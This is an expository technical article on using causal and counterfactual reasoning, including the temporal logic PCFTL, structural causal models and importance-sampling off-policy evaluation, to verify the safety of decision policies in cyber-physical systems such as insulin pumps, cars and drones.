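# Verifying the safety of AI decision policies in cyber-physical systems with causal and counterfactual reasoning

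## Cyber-physical systems, decision policies and three kinds of causal question

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software monitors and controls. Examples include insulin pumps, ventilators, driverless cars and aircraft on autopilot. DDV Lab's page *Nicola Paoletti*, which profiles a verification researcher at King's College London, lists avionics, autonomous vehicles and biomedical devices among the domains where an error in such a system can be fatal. The software follows a rule for what to do in each situation, and eventually someone will want to change that rule. A hospital might want its insulin pumps to dose more aggressively after meals, or a carmaker might want its cars to brake earlier.

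Testing the new rule by running it could hurt someone, and a short trial might well miss serious harm because such harm is usually rare. But the operator has records of how the system behaved under the old rule. Researchers in causal inference and in formal verification (the branch of computer science concerned with showing that a system meets a stated requirement) have been working out how to use those records to judge whether the new rule would be safe from now on and whether it would have prevented a particular recorded accident.

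Learned controllers make this harder. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, a project description from the British doctoral training centre Safe and Trusted AI, notes that machine-learning models now serve as the controller's rule or as the model of its surroundings. Nobody can find the faults in a neural network's rule by reading it. The decisions also come in sequence, so a dose at noon changes the glucose reading on which the one o'clock dose depends. Evaluating each decision separately, as one might with an image classifier's answers, is therefore not enough.

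### States, actions and paths

The standard mathematical model here is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It usually also includes a reward, which is a number for each state and action. For the insulin pump, a state might combine the current glucose reading with the insulin still active in the body, and an action would be a dose. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything about the past that affects what happens next, such as the insulin still active from earlier doses.

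A policy $\pi$ is the rule the controller uses to pick an action in each state. Changing the controller's settings gives a different policy $\pi'$, even if the two differ in only a few states. A path is one recorded or simulated sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, ending in a state.

A safety property is a statement that is either true or false of a given path, such as "glucose stays above the threshold for the next 20 steps". Because the transitions are random, few policies will satisfy an interesting property on every path. A more realistic requirement is that a path generated under $\pi$ satisfies the property with at least a given probability, such as 99%.

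### Seeing, doing and imagining

An operator considering a new decision policy can ask three kinds of question about a safety property. The observational question is how often the property holds under the current policy. The interventional question is how often it will hold if the operator switches to the new policy. The counterfactual question is whether, on a particular recorded path where the property failed, it would have held if the new policy had been running. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in linking these kinds of question to seeing, doing and imagining.

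The observational answer can be badly wrong as an answer to the other two questions, however many records there are. A worked example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows this. In an imaginary population, a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to some disease, but nobody records which people. Of the resistant, 95% have a symptom, hypertension, and nobody else does. Physicians prescribe a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of those without it. Among patients who take the drug, all of the resistant survive and none of the others do. Without it, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the others survive.

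In the records of this population, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet survival would be 25% if a health official gave the drug to everybody and 40% if she gave it to nobody. The comparison in the records gives the wrong sign for the drug's average effect because the physicians used the symptom to decide whom to treat, which directed the drug towards people who could benefit. Overall survival under their policy is about 44%, higher than under either blanket rule.

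Of the patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved about 2%. The figure for the whole population is 25%, even though the imagined change, giving the drug, is the same. The figures differ because someone who went untreated and died almost certainly lacked the resistance. Among the untreated who survived, only about 11% would have survived on the drug. Survival with the drug is therefore 74%, 25% or 2%, depending on the question. An accident investigator needs the 2% figure rather than the 25%, because the investigation concerns a case in which the harm has already occurred.

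The example is contrived, but Bareinboim and colleagues also prove a general theorem. For almost all causal models (in a precise measure-theoretic sense), data of one kind do not determine the answers to questions of the higher kinds. Records of the present policy do not by themselves determine what another policy would do. Even a perfect experiment does not in general determine the counterfactual, since nobody can bring back the patients who died and treat them the other way. Answering these questions therefore requires an assumption about how the system produces its outcomes.

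### Keeping the luck, changing the policy

The usual way to state such an assumption is a structural causal model: a set of equations, each of which fixes one variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write an MDP in this form with two main equations,

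$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t).$$

$U_t$ represents all the randomness in the transition, including gusts of wind, a patient's metabolism that afternoon, and anything else the state leaves out. Given $U_t$, the transition is deterministic. An intervention is an imposed change to the equations, which in this setting nearly always means replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ and leaving $f$ unchanged.

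A counterfactual is then the result of three steps, which Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, set out as an algorithm:

1. Abduction: revise the probabilities of the noise so that they fit what the records show.
2. Action: replace the old policy by the new one in the equations.
3. Prediction: run the changed equations with the revised noise.

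The same procedure answers the other two kinds of question when one step is left out. Without the action step, the answer is observational. Without the abduction step, the new policy is run with fresh noise drawn from the original distribution, and the answer is interventional. A counterfactual answer needs both steps because it describes what would have happened under a different policy with the same noise.

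The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that these steps define a counterfactual in a structural causal model, rather than estimate a quantity that could be measured independently, and that the answer depends strongly on exactly how the noise enters the equations. Holding the noise fixed is also a choice. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the standard approach as keeping the background conditions the same in the real and imagined cases and accounting for any difference by changing the causal laws. This seems the right choice for judging a controller, since the operator can change the policy but not the weather.

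### A robot that strays into the unsafe region

Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, give an example small enough to do by hand. A robot moves in a plane. Its state and its action are both pairs of numbers, and

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + A_t + U_t,$$

so the robot ends up where it was, plus the move it attempted, plus a random push. The unsafe region is everything from the corner $[1, 2]$ upwards and to the right: first coordinate at least 1 and second coordinate at least 2. The safety property is that the robot never enters it during three moves.

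On the recorded path, the robot starts at $[0, 0]$ and passes through $[0.1, 0.5]$ and $[0.8, 1.75]$ to $[1.3, 2.1]$. The last position is in the unsafe region, so the property fails. Would another policy have prevented this failure?

Rearranging the equation gives $U_t = S_{t+1} - S_t - A_t$, so abduction only requires subtraction. In the first move, the robot tried to go up by 1 but went from $[0, 0]$ to $[0.1, 0.5]$, so the push was $[0.1, -0.5]$. The same calculation gives $[-0.3, 0.25]$ and $[0.5, 0.35]$ for the other two moves.

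For the action step, suppose that under the new policy the first move is $[0, 0.5]$ instead of $[0, 1]$, the second is the same as before, and the third is $[-0.4, -0.2]$ instead of no move at all. Prediction then means adding up again, with the new moves and the old pushes:

| | Recorded position | Recorded action | Recovered push | New action | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0.1, −0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] |
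| Move 2 | [0.1, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [−0.3, 0.25] | [1, 1] | [0.1, 0] |
| Move 3 | [0.8, 1.75] | [0, 0] | [0.5, 0.35] | [−0.4, −0.2] | [0.8, 1.25] |
| End | [1.3, 2.1] | | | | [0.9, 1.4] |

The new path ends at $[0.9, 1.4]$, short of the corner in both coordinates, and none of its earlier positions are in the unsafe region either. The new policy would have kept the robot safe on this occasion.

The old policy's three recorded actions add up to $[1, 2]$, the corner of the unsafe region, and the pushes carried the robot inside. Changing either the first or the third action alone would have kept it out. With only the first changed, the robot ends at $[1.3, 1.6]$, and with only the third changed, at $[0.9, 1.9]$. The new actions are not safe under all pushes, though. They add up to $[0.6, 1.3]$, so in a fresh run, pushes totalling at least 0.4 in the first coordinate and 0.7 in the second would put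 the robot in the unsafe region at the end. On the recorded run the pushes totalled $[0.3, 0.1]$. The counterfactual answer is therefore yes, while the interventional answer for the same three actions is a probability that depends on how the pushes vary.

The plain yes depends on the equation, which adds the push to the position and so assumes that the robot would have met the same push wherever it stood. If the upward push in the second move came from a slippery patch of floor at $[0.1, 0.5]$, a robot at $[0.1, 0]$ might have missed the patch, and the calculation would have to change.

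### When nobody can solve for the noise

The robot is easy because exactly one push fits each recorded move. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) study the class of equations with this feature, in which noise values and outcomes correspond one to one for any given causes. The class includes equations with added noise, like the robot's, and equations where the noise is first multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the state, as when gusts push a fast car around more than a slow one.

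Invertibility is enough if an engineer knows the equation, but not if she has to learn it from records. For a single-number outcome, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show that the data determine the counterfactuals when the noise is independent of the causes and the outcome either strictly increases or strictly decreases with the noise. Their counterexample shows that independence is not enough without the second condition, and they note that it is unclear how to extend that condition to outcomes with several dimensions. The robot's position has two dimensions, so even this toy case would need some other condition if its equation were not known in advance.

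When states are discrete, many values of the noise lead to the same next state, so the record narrows down the noise without determining it. Worse, the transition probabilities do not determine the equation. An invented example shows how much this leaves undetermined. A drone either lands or crashes, and it crashes with probability 0.3 under its present approach manoeuvre and 0.2 under a gentler one. If it crashed on one recorded flight under the present manoeuvre, would it also have crashed under the gentler one?

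Suppose the noise is a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In one possible model, the present manoeuvre ends in a crash when the number is below 0.3, and the gentler one does when it is below 0.2. The recorded crash means the number was below 0.3, and two-thirds of that range is also below 0.2, so the gentler manoeuvre would probably have crashed too. In another model, the present manoeuvre still crashes below 0.3, but the gentler one crashes only above 0.8, so it would certainly have avoided the recorded crash. Both models give the same crash probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, so they could not be distinguished by any number of flight records or trials of either manoeuvre.

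Lally and colleagues call this causal uncertainty, and observe that much existing work deals with it by fixing one structural causal model, typically the Gumbel-max model. The alternative is to compute the range of answers across all the models that fit. For the drone, with no further assumptions, that range is 0 to two-thirds. There is also statistical uncertainty, because the 0.3 and the 0.2 would be estimates from a finite number of flights.

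### Why ordinary verification is not enough

Engineers have had tools for checking safety properties for decades. They write the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, insert the policy into the MDP so that only chance is left, and compute the probability that the property holds. Kazemi and colleagues point out that this evaluates the formula on only one fixed configuration of the system, with one controller and one set of dynamics. To answer an interventional question, an engineer who trusts her model can swap the policy by hand and run the check again, but the formula does not include the comparison between the policies. The rerun also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same when the policy changes, and the drug example shows how numbers taken from records can break that assumption. Rerunning the check does not help with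 a counterfactual question, because the check starts from a state and averages over fresh noise, ignoring the recorded path and the particular pushes that the robot met. An investigator asking about that one run would get the robot's chance of staying safe across all possible runs.

The first step is therefore to express the change of policy in the formula, and Kazemi and colleagues designed the logic PCFTL for this purpose. The next step is to estimate from the logs how the changed policy would perform on average, allowing for hidden causes and model errors. For a single recorded case, the remaining steps are to reconstruct what would have happened, decide whether the formula holds, and trace a failure back to the decisions that caused it.

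## Writing a what-if safety question as a logical formula

The claim that a patient would have been safe on a new dosing policy doesn't specify how long she had to stay safe, how likely that had to be, when the pump would have switched policies, or whether chance events would have been the same. A formula can specify all four. PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic) extends an older logic, PCTL*, which could express times and probabilities but not a change of policy.

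### Times and probabilities

The basic parts of a PCTL* formula are labels that are true in some states of the MDP and false in the others. For an insulin pump, *low* might be true in every state where the glucose reading is below the clinic's threshold. Temporal operators turn labels into statements about a path. Their time bounds count steps from the state where the evaluation starts, which is step 0:

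- $\mathcal{G}_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ ("always"): $\phi$ holds at every step from $a$ to $b$.
- $\mathcal{F}_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ ("eventually"): $\phi$ holds at one or more of the steps from $a$ to $b$.
- $\mathcal{X}\,\phi$ ("next"): $\phi$ holds at step 1.
- $\phi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\phi_2$ ("until"): $\phi_2$ holds at some step from $a$ to $b$, and $\phi_1$ holds at every step before that one.

Only "until" needs a definition, since "eventually $\phi$" means "true until $\phi$" and "always $\phi$" means "not eventually not $\phi$". The operators also combine. For a robot, $\neg \mathit{unsafe}\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,10]}\;\mathit{goal}$ means it must reach its goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe region. For a pump, $\mathcal{G}_{[0,100]}(\mathit{low} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,3]}\neg \mathit{low})$ means the patient recovers from any low reading within three steps.

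Each of these is true or false of a single path. The probability operator turns it into a statement about all the paths that could follow. The formula $P_{\ge 0.99}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,20]}\neg \mathit{low})$ is true if the paths with no low reading from step 0 to step 20 have a total probability of at least 99%. Replacing $P_{\ge 0.99}$ with $P_{=?}$ gives the probability itself. Because "always" ($\mathcal{G}$) is inside the brackets, the 99% applies to all 21 readings together. Requiring a 99% chance of safety for each reading separately would be much weaker, because if the readings were independent, the chance that all 21 were safe would be only 81%.

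When engineers check an MDP against a PCTL* formula, they normally compute the highest or lowest probability over all policies, or fix one policy beforehand. They cannot express a what-if question by making the new behaviour the condition of an implication. The formula $\mathit{brake} \rightarrow \mathit{gap}$ ("if the car brakes, the gap stays safe") is true whenever *brake* is false, so on a recorded path where the car never braked, it is true at every step, even if the car hit the car in front.

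### Adding the change of policy

Kazemi and colleagues replace the probability operator with

$$I_{@t}.P_{\bowtie p}(\phi).$$

Here $\phi$ is a statement about a path, as before, $\bowtie$ is one of $<$, $\le$, $\ge$ and $>$, and $p$ is the probability threshold. The change $I$ takes effect $t$ steps before the end of the recorded path. $I$ could be any change to the structural equations, but Kazemi and colleagues concentrate on replacing one policy with another, written $\pi \leftarrow \pi'$. The new policy then stays in force. An empty change, $\emptyset$, keeps the old policy.

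To evaluate the formula on a recorded path $\tau$, one goes back $t$ steps to the state the system was in at the time. The transition probabilities for the next $t$ steps are then no longer the MDP's own, because the recorded transitions carry information about the noise. Revising them to fit the record gives a counterfactual MDP, $\mathcal{P}'$. The last step is to let $\pi'$ choose the actions in $\mathcal{P}'$ and add up the probability of the paths on which $\phi$ holds:

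$$I_{@t}.P_{=?}(\phi) = P_{\mathcal{P}'}\big(\{\tau' \in \mathit{Paths}_{\mathcal{P}',\pi'} : \tau' \models \phi\}\big).$$

The formula with a threshold is true if this number satisfies $\bowtie p$.

For the robot that strayed into the unsafe region, the question of whether three different moves would have kept it out is written $I_{@3}.P_{\ge 1}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,3]}\neg \mathit{unsafe})$. The subscript is @3 because the path starts three steps before its end. The formula is true, and the probability can only be 0 or 1 here because the record determines every push exactly.

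For the drone that crashed on its approach, the answer depends on the causal model. PCFTL uses the Gumbel-max model, which gives $I_{@1}.P_{=?}(\mathcal{X}\,\mathit{crash})$ a value of two-thirds when $I$ is the switch to the gentler manoeuvre. This is the highest value the flight data allow. An investigator who checks whether the drone would have crashed with probability at least one half after the switch therefore gets "true", but another model that fits the same data gives "false". The formula does not show which model was used, and Lally and colleagues warn that fixing one model can lead to invalid conclusions.

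A probability of violation does not distinguish one low reading from six. PCFTL therefore has a reward operator, $I_{@t}.R^{\le k}_{\bowtie r}$, which compares the expected total reward over $k$ steps with $r$, starting with the state where the change takes effect. Suppose each reading in the target range has a reward of 1 and every other reading has a reward of 0. Then $I_{@12}.R^{\le 12}_{\ge 10}$ means that if the new policy had taken effect twelve steps ago, the expected number of readings in range would have been at least 10 out of 12.

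The remaining two operators compare policies. The first, $\Delta^{I_1,I_0}_{@t}.P_{\bowtie p}(\phi)$, takes the probability of $\phi$ under the change $I_1$, subtracts the probability under $I_0$, and compares the difference with $p$, which can now range from −1 to 1. The second, $\Delta^{I_1,I_0}_{@t}.R^{\le k}_{\bowtie r}$, does the same for expected reward. Setting $I_0$ to $\emptyset$ compares a new policy with the present one. No PCFTL formula directly expresses the average effect of a policy on a whole population, because the evaluation always starts from a particular path. An analyst who wants the average has to compute the effect from each possible starting state and average the results.

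### What the number of steps back decides

The same operator covers all three kinds of causal question, depending on $t$ and on whether there is a change:

| | No change ($\emptyset$) | New policy ($\pi \leftarrow \pi'$) |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | Ordinary probability: how likely $\phi$ is from now on under the present policy | Intervention: how likely $\phi$ is from now on if the operator switches now |
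| $t > 0$ | Replay: whether $\phi$ held on the recorded path | Counterfactual: how likely $\phi$ would have been if the switch had come $t$ steps ago |

When $t = 0$, there are no recorded transitions after the switch, so there is no noise to recover. The counterfactual MDP is the original MDP started from the current state. If the policy also stays the same, the formula is an ordinary PCTL* probability, so anything that can be written in PCTL* can also be written in PCFTL.

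The replay entry in the table may look pointless, but it provides a check on the method. Kazemi and colleagues prove that with the old policy and the recovered noise, the counterfactual MDP reproduces the recorded path with probability 1. It also gives a baseline for comparisons. One of their example formulas is

$$\emptyset_{@t}.P_{<p}(\mathcal{G}_{[a,b]}\phi) \;\rightarrow\; I_{@t}.P_{\ge p}(\mathcal{G}_{[a,b]}\phi),$$

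which means that if the old policy fell short of the required safety probability $p$, the new one would have met it. In an earlier version of the paper, they call this a regret monitor. Since it is an "if" formula, it is also true of every path on which the old policy did well enough. An operator who wants to pick out only the cases worth regretting should replace the arrow with "and".

### Why the current state is not enough

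Because of the Markov assumption, the current state is enough to evaluate a PCTL* formula, but evaluating a counterfactual formula also requires the path. Suppose a second robot also started at $[0, 0]$ and reached $[1.3, 2.1]$ after three moves, but its own moves added up to only $[0.8, 1.3]$ and the pushes to $[0.5, 0.8]$. Both robots are now in the same state, so every PCTL* formula has the same truth value for them. The new moves, which add up to $[0.6, 1.3]$, would have kept the original robot out of the unsafe region, but the second would have ended inside it, at $[1.1, 2.1]$. The formula $I_{@3}.P_{\ge 1}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,3]}\neg \mathit{unsafe})$ is therefore true for the original robot and false for the second.

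Only the last $t$ transitions matter, so a question about a pump's past hour can be evaluated without storing its whole history. Part of the path can also be hypothetical, because PCFTL allows one what-if inside another. Kazemi and colleagues give an example in which $\pi'$ had taken over $t$ steps ago. The formula expresses the probability that a violation would have occurred at a given later step and that a third policy $\pi''$ would then have offered a better chance of recovery than $\pi'$. Their checking procedure does not handle nested formulas like this one because the number of samples grows exponentially with the nesting.

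### Two policies that look equally safe

The time bounds in $\phi$ can extend beyond the end of the record. Kazemi and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which a system must avoid an obstacle for $H$ steps, written $\mathcal{G}_{[0,H]}\neg \mathit{obstacle}$. The recorded path under the old policy is shorter than $H$ and does not hit the obstacle, and neither does the counterfactual path under the new policy. Comparing the policies only over the recorded period, as in earlier work on counterfactuals in MDPs, would make them look equally safe.

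But the two paths end in different places. The old policy may have left the system heading towards the obstacle, while the new one would have left it well clear. PCFTL therefore continues both paths up to $H$, each under its own policy. It uses the original transition probabilities for these extra steps because there is no recorded noise to hold fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record covers five steps and $H$ is 10. The chance of avoiding the obstacle for another five steps is 80% from the state where the old policy left the system, and 97% from the state where the new policy would have left it. Then $\Delta^{I,\emptyset}_{@5}.P_{=?}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,5]}\neg \mathit{obstacle})$ is 0, because both policies avoid the obstacle for the first five steps. With the bound raised to 10, the difference is 0.17.

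This seems to be the right way to judge which policy was driving more safely, since a policy should not be rated fully safe just because it has not crashed yet. It is less useful for deciding whether to switch policies now. The system is where the old policy left it, so an operator making that decision needs $\Delta^{I,\emptyset}_{@0}$, which starts both policies from the actual position. The new policy's advantage may be smaller from there, or gone.

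### Four questions about pumps and cars

Suppose an insulin pump makes a decision every five minutes and a car's distance control makes one every half-second. The label *gap* is true when the car is at least the required distance from the vehicle ahead. In both examples, $I$ replaces the current policy with a more cautious one.

| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| If the pump switches now, is the chance of two hours without a low reading at least 99%? | $I_{@0}.P_{\ge 0.99}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,24]}\neg \mathit{low})$ |
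| Glucose was normal an hour ago and has since gone low. If the pump had switched an hour ago, would the chance of avoiding this have been at least 90%? | $I_{@12}.P_{\ge 0.9}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,12]}\neg \mathit{low})$ |
| Is the cautious policy more likely than the present one to keep the gap for the next ten seconds? | $\Delta^{I,\emptyset}_{@0}.P_{>0}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,20]}\,\mathit{gap})$ |
| If the car had switched five seconds ago, would it have at least a 99% chance of keeping the gap for ten seconds from now? | $I_{@10}.P_{\ge 0.99}(\mathcal{G}_{[10,30]}\,\mathit{gap})$ |

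The last one is easy to get wrong because time bounds in PCFTL count from the moment of the switch, not from the present. Ten seconds is 20 steps, but the natural translation, $I_{@10}.P_{\ge 0.99}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,20]}\,\mathit{gap})$, covers the past five seconds and only the next five. If the car was already too close when it switched, the formula is false even if the new policy would have restored the gap by now. It can also be true when the car is likely to get too close seven seconds from now. To start from the present, one has to add $t$ to both bounds or, equivalently, write $\mathcal{F}_{[10,10]}$ in front of $\mathcal{G}_{[0,20]}$.

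An investigator might make a different mistake with the question about the past hour, by cutting off the record at the reading from an hour ago and checking $I_{@0}.P_{\ge 0.9}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,12]}\neg \mathit{low})$ from there. The policy, starting state and period are all correct, but the formula is now interventional, so it ignores what actually happened during that hour.

Even a correctly translated question can get a wrong answer if the state leaves out something relevant. Suppose the patient ate something sugary because her reading was low, and nobody recorded it. The snack then counts as noise, so she eats it in the counterfactual hour too, whether or not she needs it. This makes the new policy look better at preventing later low readings than it would have been. The solution is to add food to the MDP's state, since rewording the formula won't help.

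### Altering the record instead of the model

PCFTL is one of several attempts to combine temporal logic with what-if questions. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if A had been true, B would have been true" means roughly that B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. "B might have been true" means that B holds in at least one of those worlds. The paper treats worlds as infinite paths and writes A and B in QPTL, a temporal logic without probabilities. QPTL adds to the usual operators a limited ability to count, so it can express, for example, that something happens at an odd-numbered step.

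The paper's example is an elevator that serves three floors and, on the recorded path, moves between the bottom and middle floors forever. The statement "if the elevator had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor" is true, because every small change to the record that includes two upward moves in a row leads there. Under the same condition, it is false that the elevator would have been at the top two steps after the start, since the two moves could have come later, but true that it *might* have been there by then.

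Lewis's original definitions get the last two wrong in this setting. They assume that any two alternatives can be ranked by closeness to the actual world, with ties allowed. For paths, it is more natural to call one alternative closer than another only if its changes are a subset of the other's, and then an early double move and a late one are not comparable. Under Lewis's "would", one favourable group of closest paths can be enough to make the statement true, so Finkbeiner and Siber add a stricter "would" that covers all such groups and a matching, looser "might". Sometimes there is no closest path. For example, when we suppose that the elevator had eventually only moved down, any altered path can be brought closer to the record by delaying the change for one more trip.

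Kazemi and colleagues describe this approach as model-agnostic because it changes the recorded path rather than the process that generated it. That description needs some qualification, because an engineer can restrict the alternatives to paths that obey the system's dynamics, as the elevator example does. She cannot, however, include a noise term or a probability. In the drone example, if closeness depends only on the actions, a landing and a crash under the gentler manoeuvre are equally close to the recorded crash. The verdict is then that the drone might have landed and might have crashed, even if the gentler manoeuvre crashes only one time in a million. If closeness also depends on the outcome, the closest path is the one that changes the manoeuvre and keeps the crash, so the verdict is that the drone would have crashed. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of closeness measure,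 much as it depends on the choice of causal model in PCFTL.

The would-and-might approach is more useful when the alternatives are hard to describe as a policy change. For example, "if the elevator had at some point moved up twice in a row" describes a pattern of behaviour but not the rule that would have produced it, and PCFTL cannot express that directly. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) extends the approach to systems with several agents by adding Lewis's counterfactuals to a temporal logic of knowledge. One can then require, for example, that an agent who does not get an offer always knows a counterfactual explanation for not getting one.

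### Comparing all policies at once

Hyperproperties are requirements on several runs of a system taken together. They come from computer security, where a typical requirement is that two runs with different secrets look the same to an outsider. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) extends them to MDPs with a logic whose formulas can begin with "for every policy" or "there is a policy".

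One of their examples concerns a car on a highway that enters the opposite lane while another car is approaching. To express that this makes an accident more likely, they write that there are two policies, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, such that $\sigma_1$ never enters the lane when a car is coming, $\sigma_2$ differs from $\sigma_1$ only by doing so, and

$$P(\mathcal{F}\,\mathit{accident}_{\sigma_1}) < P(\mathcal{F}\,\mathit{accident}_{\sigma_2}).$$

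In PCFTL, one would have to name the two policies first. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic hyperproperties are strictly more expressive than the part of PCFTL with $t = 0$. They can express whether there is a policy that meets a requirement, or whether one robot's plan succeeds whatever another robot does. But this generality makes them harder to check, and Dimitrova and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every formula of their logic. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) proves the same for a related logic and shows that the problem becomes decidable if the policies have no memory and do not randomise.

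These logics cannot express counterfactuals. A formula can refer to one path under $\sigma_1$ and another under $\sigma_2$, but an MDP contains only transition probabilities, so nothing identifies which two paths had the same noise. For the drone, a formula can express that the gentler manoeuvre crashes less often, but not that it would have prevented this particular crash.

### Structural equations with a clock

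*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) uses structural equations without probabilities. In its logic, CPLTL, each variable at one step is a function of the variables and outside inputs at the previous step. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value at a chosen step. Because every influence takes at least one step, two variables can affect each other without making the equations circular, which is useful for modelling feedback loops such as the one between glucose and insulin. Formulas can also refer to the past, with operators such as "since" and "always until now".

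In their treatment example, a drug works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. Under their equations, a patient who takes it on days 2, 4 and 5 recovers on day 6. Forcing a dose on day 1 as well moves recovery to day 3, because the patient then takes the drug on days 1 and 2. The formula $[T(1) \leftarrow 1]\,R = 1$, where $T$ is treatment and $R$ is recovery, expresses this when evaluated on day 3. PCFTL is clumsier for one-off changes because its interventions normally replace the whole policy. To add a single dose on day 1, the replacement policy would need the date as part of the state.

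CPLTL is the weaker choice for questions about a change of policy. A new dosing rule would respond to glucose levels that depend on its own earlier doses, but CPLTL interventions are fixed values, so someone would have to work out all the new doses before writing the formula. CPLTL also takes the full series of outside inputs as given. This suits a system whose log records every disturbance, and the answer is then a plain yes or no. An investigator who has only the states and actions would first have to recover the inputs, and in the drone example many different values fit the record. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) relaxes the determinism by letting an equation return several possible next values, so that a change can be checked on every branch that might follow. The branches have no probabilities attached, so a requirement such as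 "at least 99%" still can't be expressed.

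## Estimating a changed policy's average safety from logs

Before switching policies, an operator usually wants to know how often the new one would keep the system safe across all the situations that will arise. In PCFTL this is $I_{@0}.P_{=?}(\phi)$, averaged over the starting states. To find the average effect of the change, the operator also needs the same probability for the present policy, which is easy to estimate as the fraction of logged paths that satisfy $\phi$. The new policy's probability has to be estimated from paths that a different policy generated, a problem called off-policy evaluation.

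One approach gives extra weight to the logged paths that the new policy would likely have produced. The other learns a model of the system from the logs and simulates the new policy in it. Both can give badly wrong estimates if the logs omit a confounder, such as the unrecorded resistance in the drug example.

### Reweighting the logged paths

The basic estimator is importance sampling. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the logged policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi'(a \mid s)$ the same for the new policy. With $n$ logged paths of $T$ steps each, the estimated probability of $\phi$ under the new policy is

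$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \models \phi], \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where the indicator is 1 if path $\tau_i$ satisfies $\phi$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is the probability of the whole path under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel out, as *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes, so the analyst needs no model of the physics.

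This convenience has a cost. Suppose a car's logged policy brakes with probability 0.2 at every step, the new one brakes with probability 0.8, and each path has five steps. Each time the car braked, the weight is multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each time it didn't, by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In a log of 10,000 paths one would expect:

| Times the car braked | Logged paths | Weight of each | Share of paths under the new policy |
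|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1,024 | 33% |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 41% |
| 3 | 512 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 3,277 | 0.001 | 0.03% |

About 67 of 10,000 paths have to represent 74% of what the new policy would do, and three of them have to represent a third of it.

The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight per step is $0.2 \times 4^2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^2 = 3.25$. Over five steps this becomes $3.25^5$, or about 363. If the outcome is only weakly related to the weights, the variance of the estimate is about 363 times what it would be if the new policy had generated the paths. The 10,000 logged paths then give an estimate about as precise as 28 paths from a live trial would. With a failure rate of 1%, a trial of that size would probably contain no failures.

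An analyst can estimate this number from any log using the effective sample size, for which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single path dominates.

The effective sample size depends heavily on how similar the logged and changed policies are. If the logged policy had braked half the time, the same 10,000 paths would have an effective sample size of about 2,150. The effective sample size also falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weight is 2.8 for paths of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. An insulin pump that makes a decision every five minutes reaches 64 steps in under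 five and a half hours.

### Getting more out of the same paths

The ordinary estimate can exceed 1. If the log happens to contain six all-braking paths instead of three, and every path in it is safe, the estimated probability of safety is about 1.29. Weighted importance sampling fixes this by dividing by the total weight instead of by $n$:

$$\hat{p}_{\mathrm{W}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \models \phi]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

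The weighted version varies less but is biased. With only one path, for example, the weight cancels out and the formula estimates the old policy's safety. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses it to predict which candidate policy will perform best, but not to decide whether that policy is safe.

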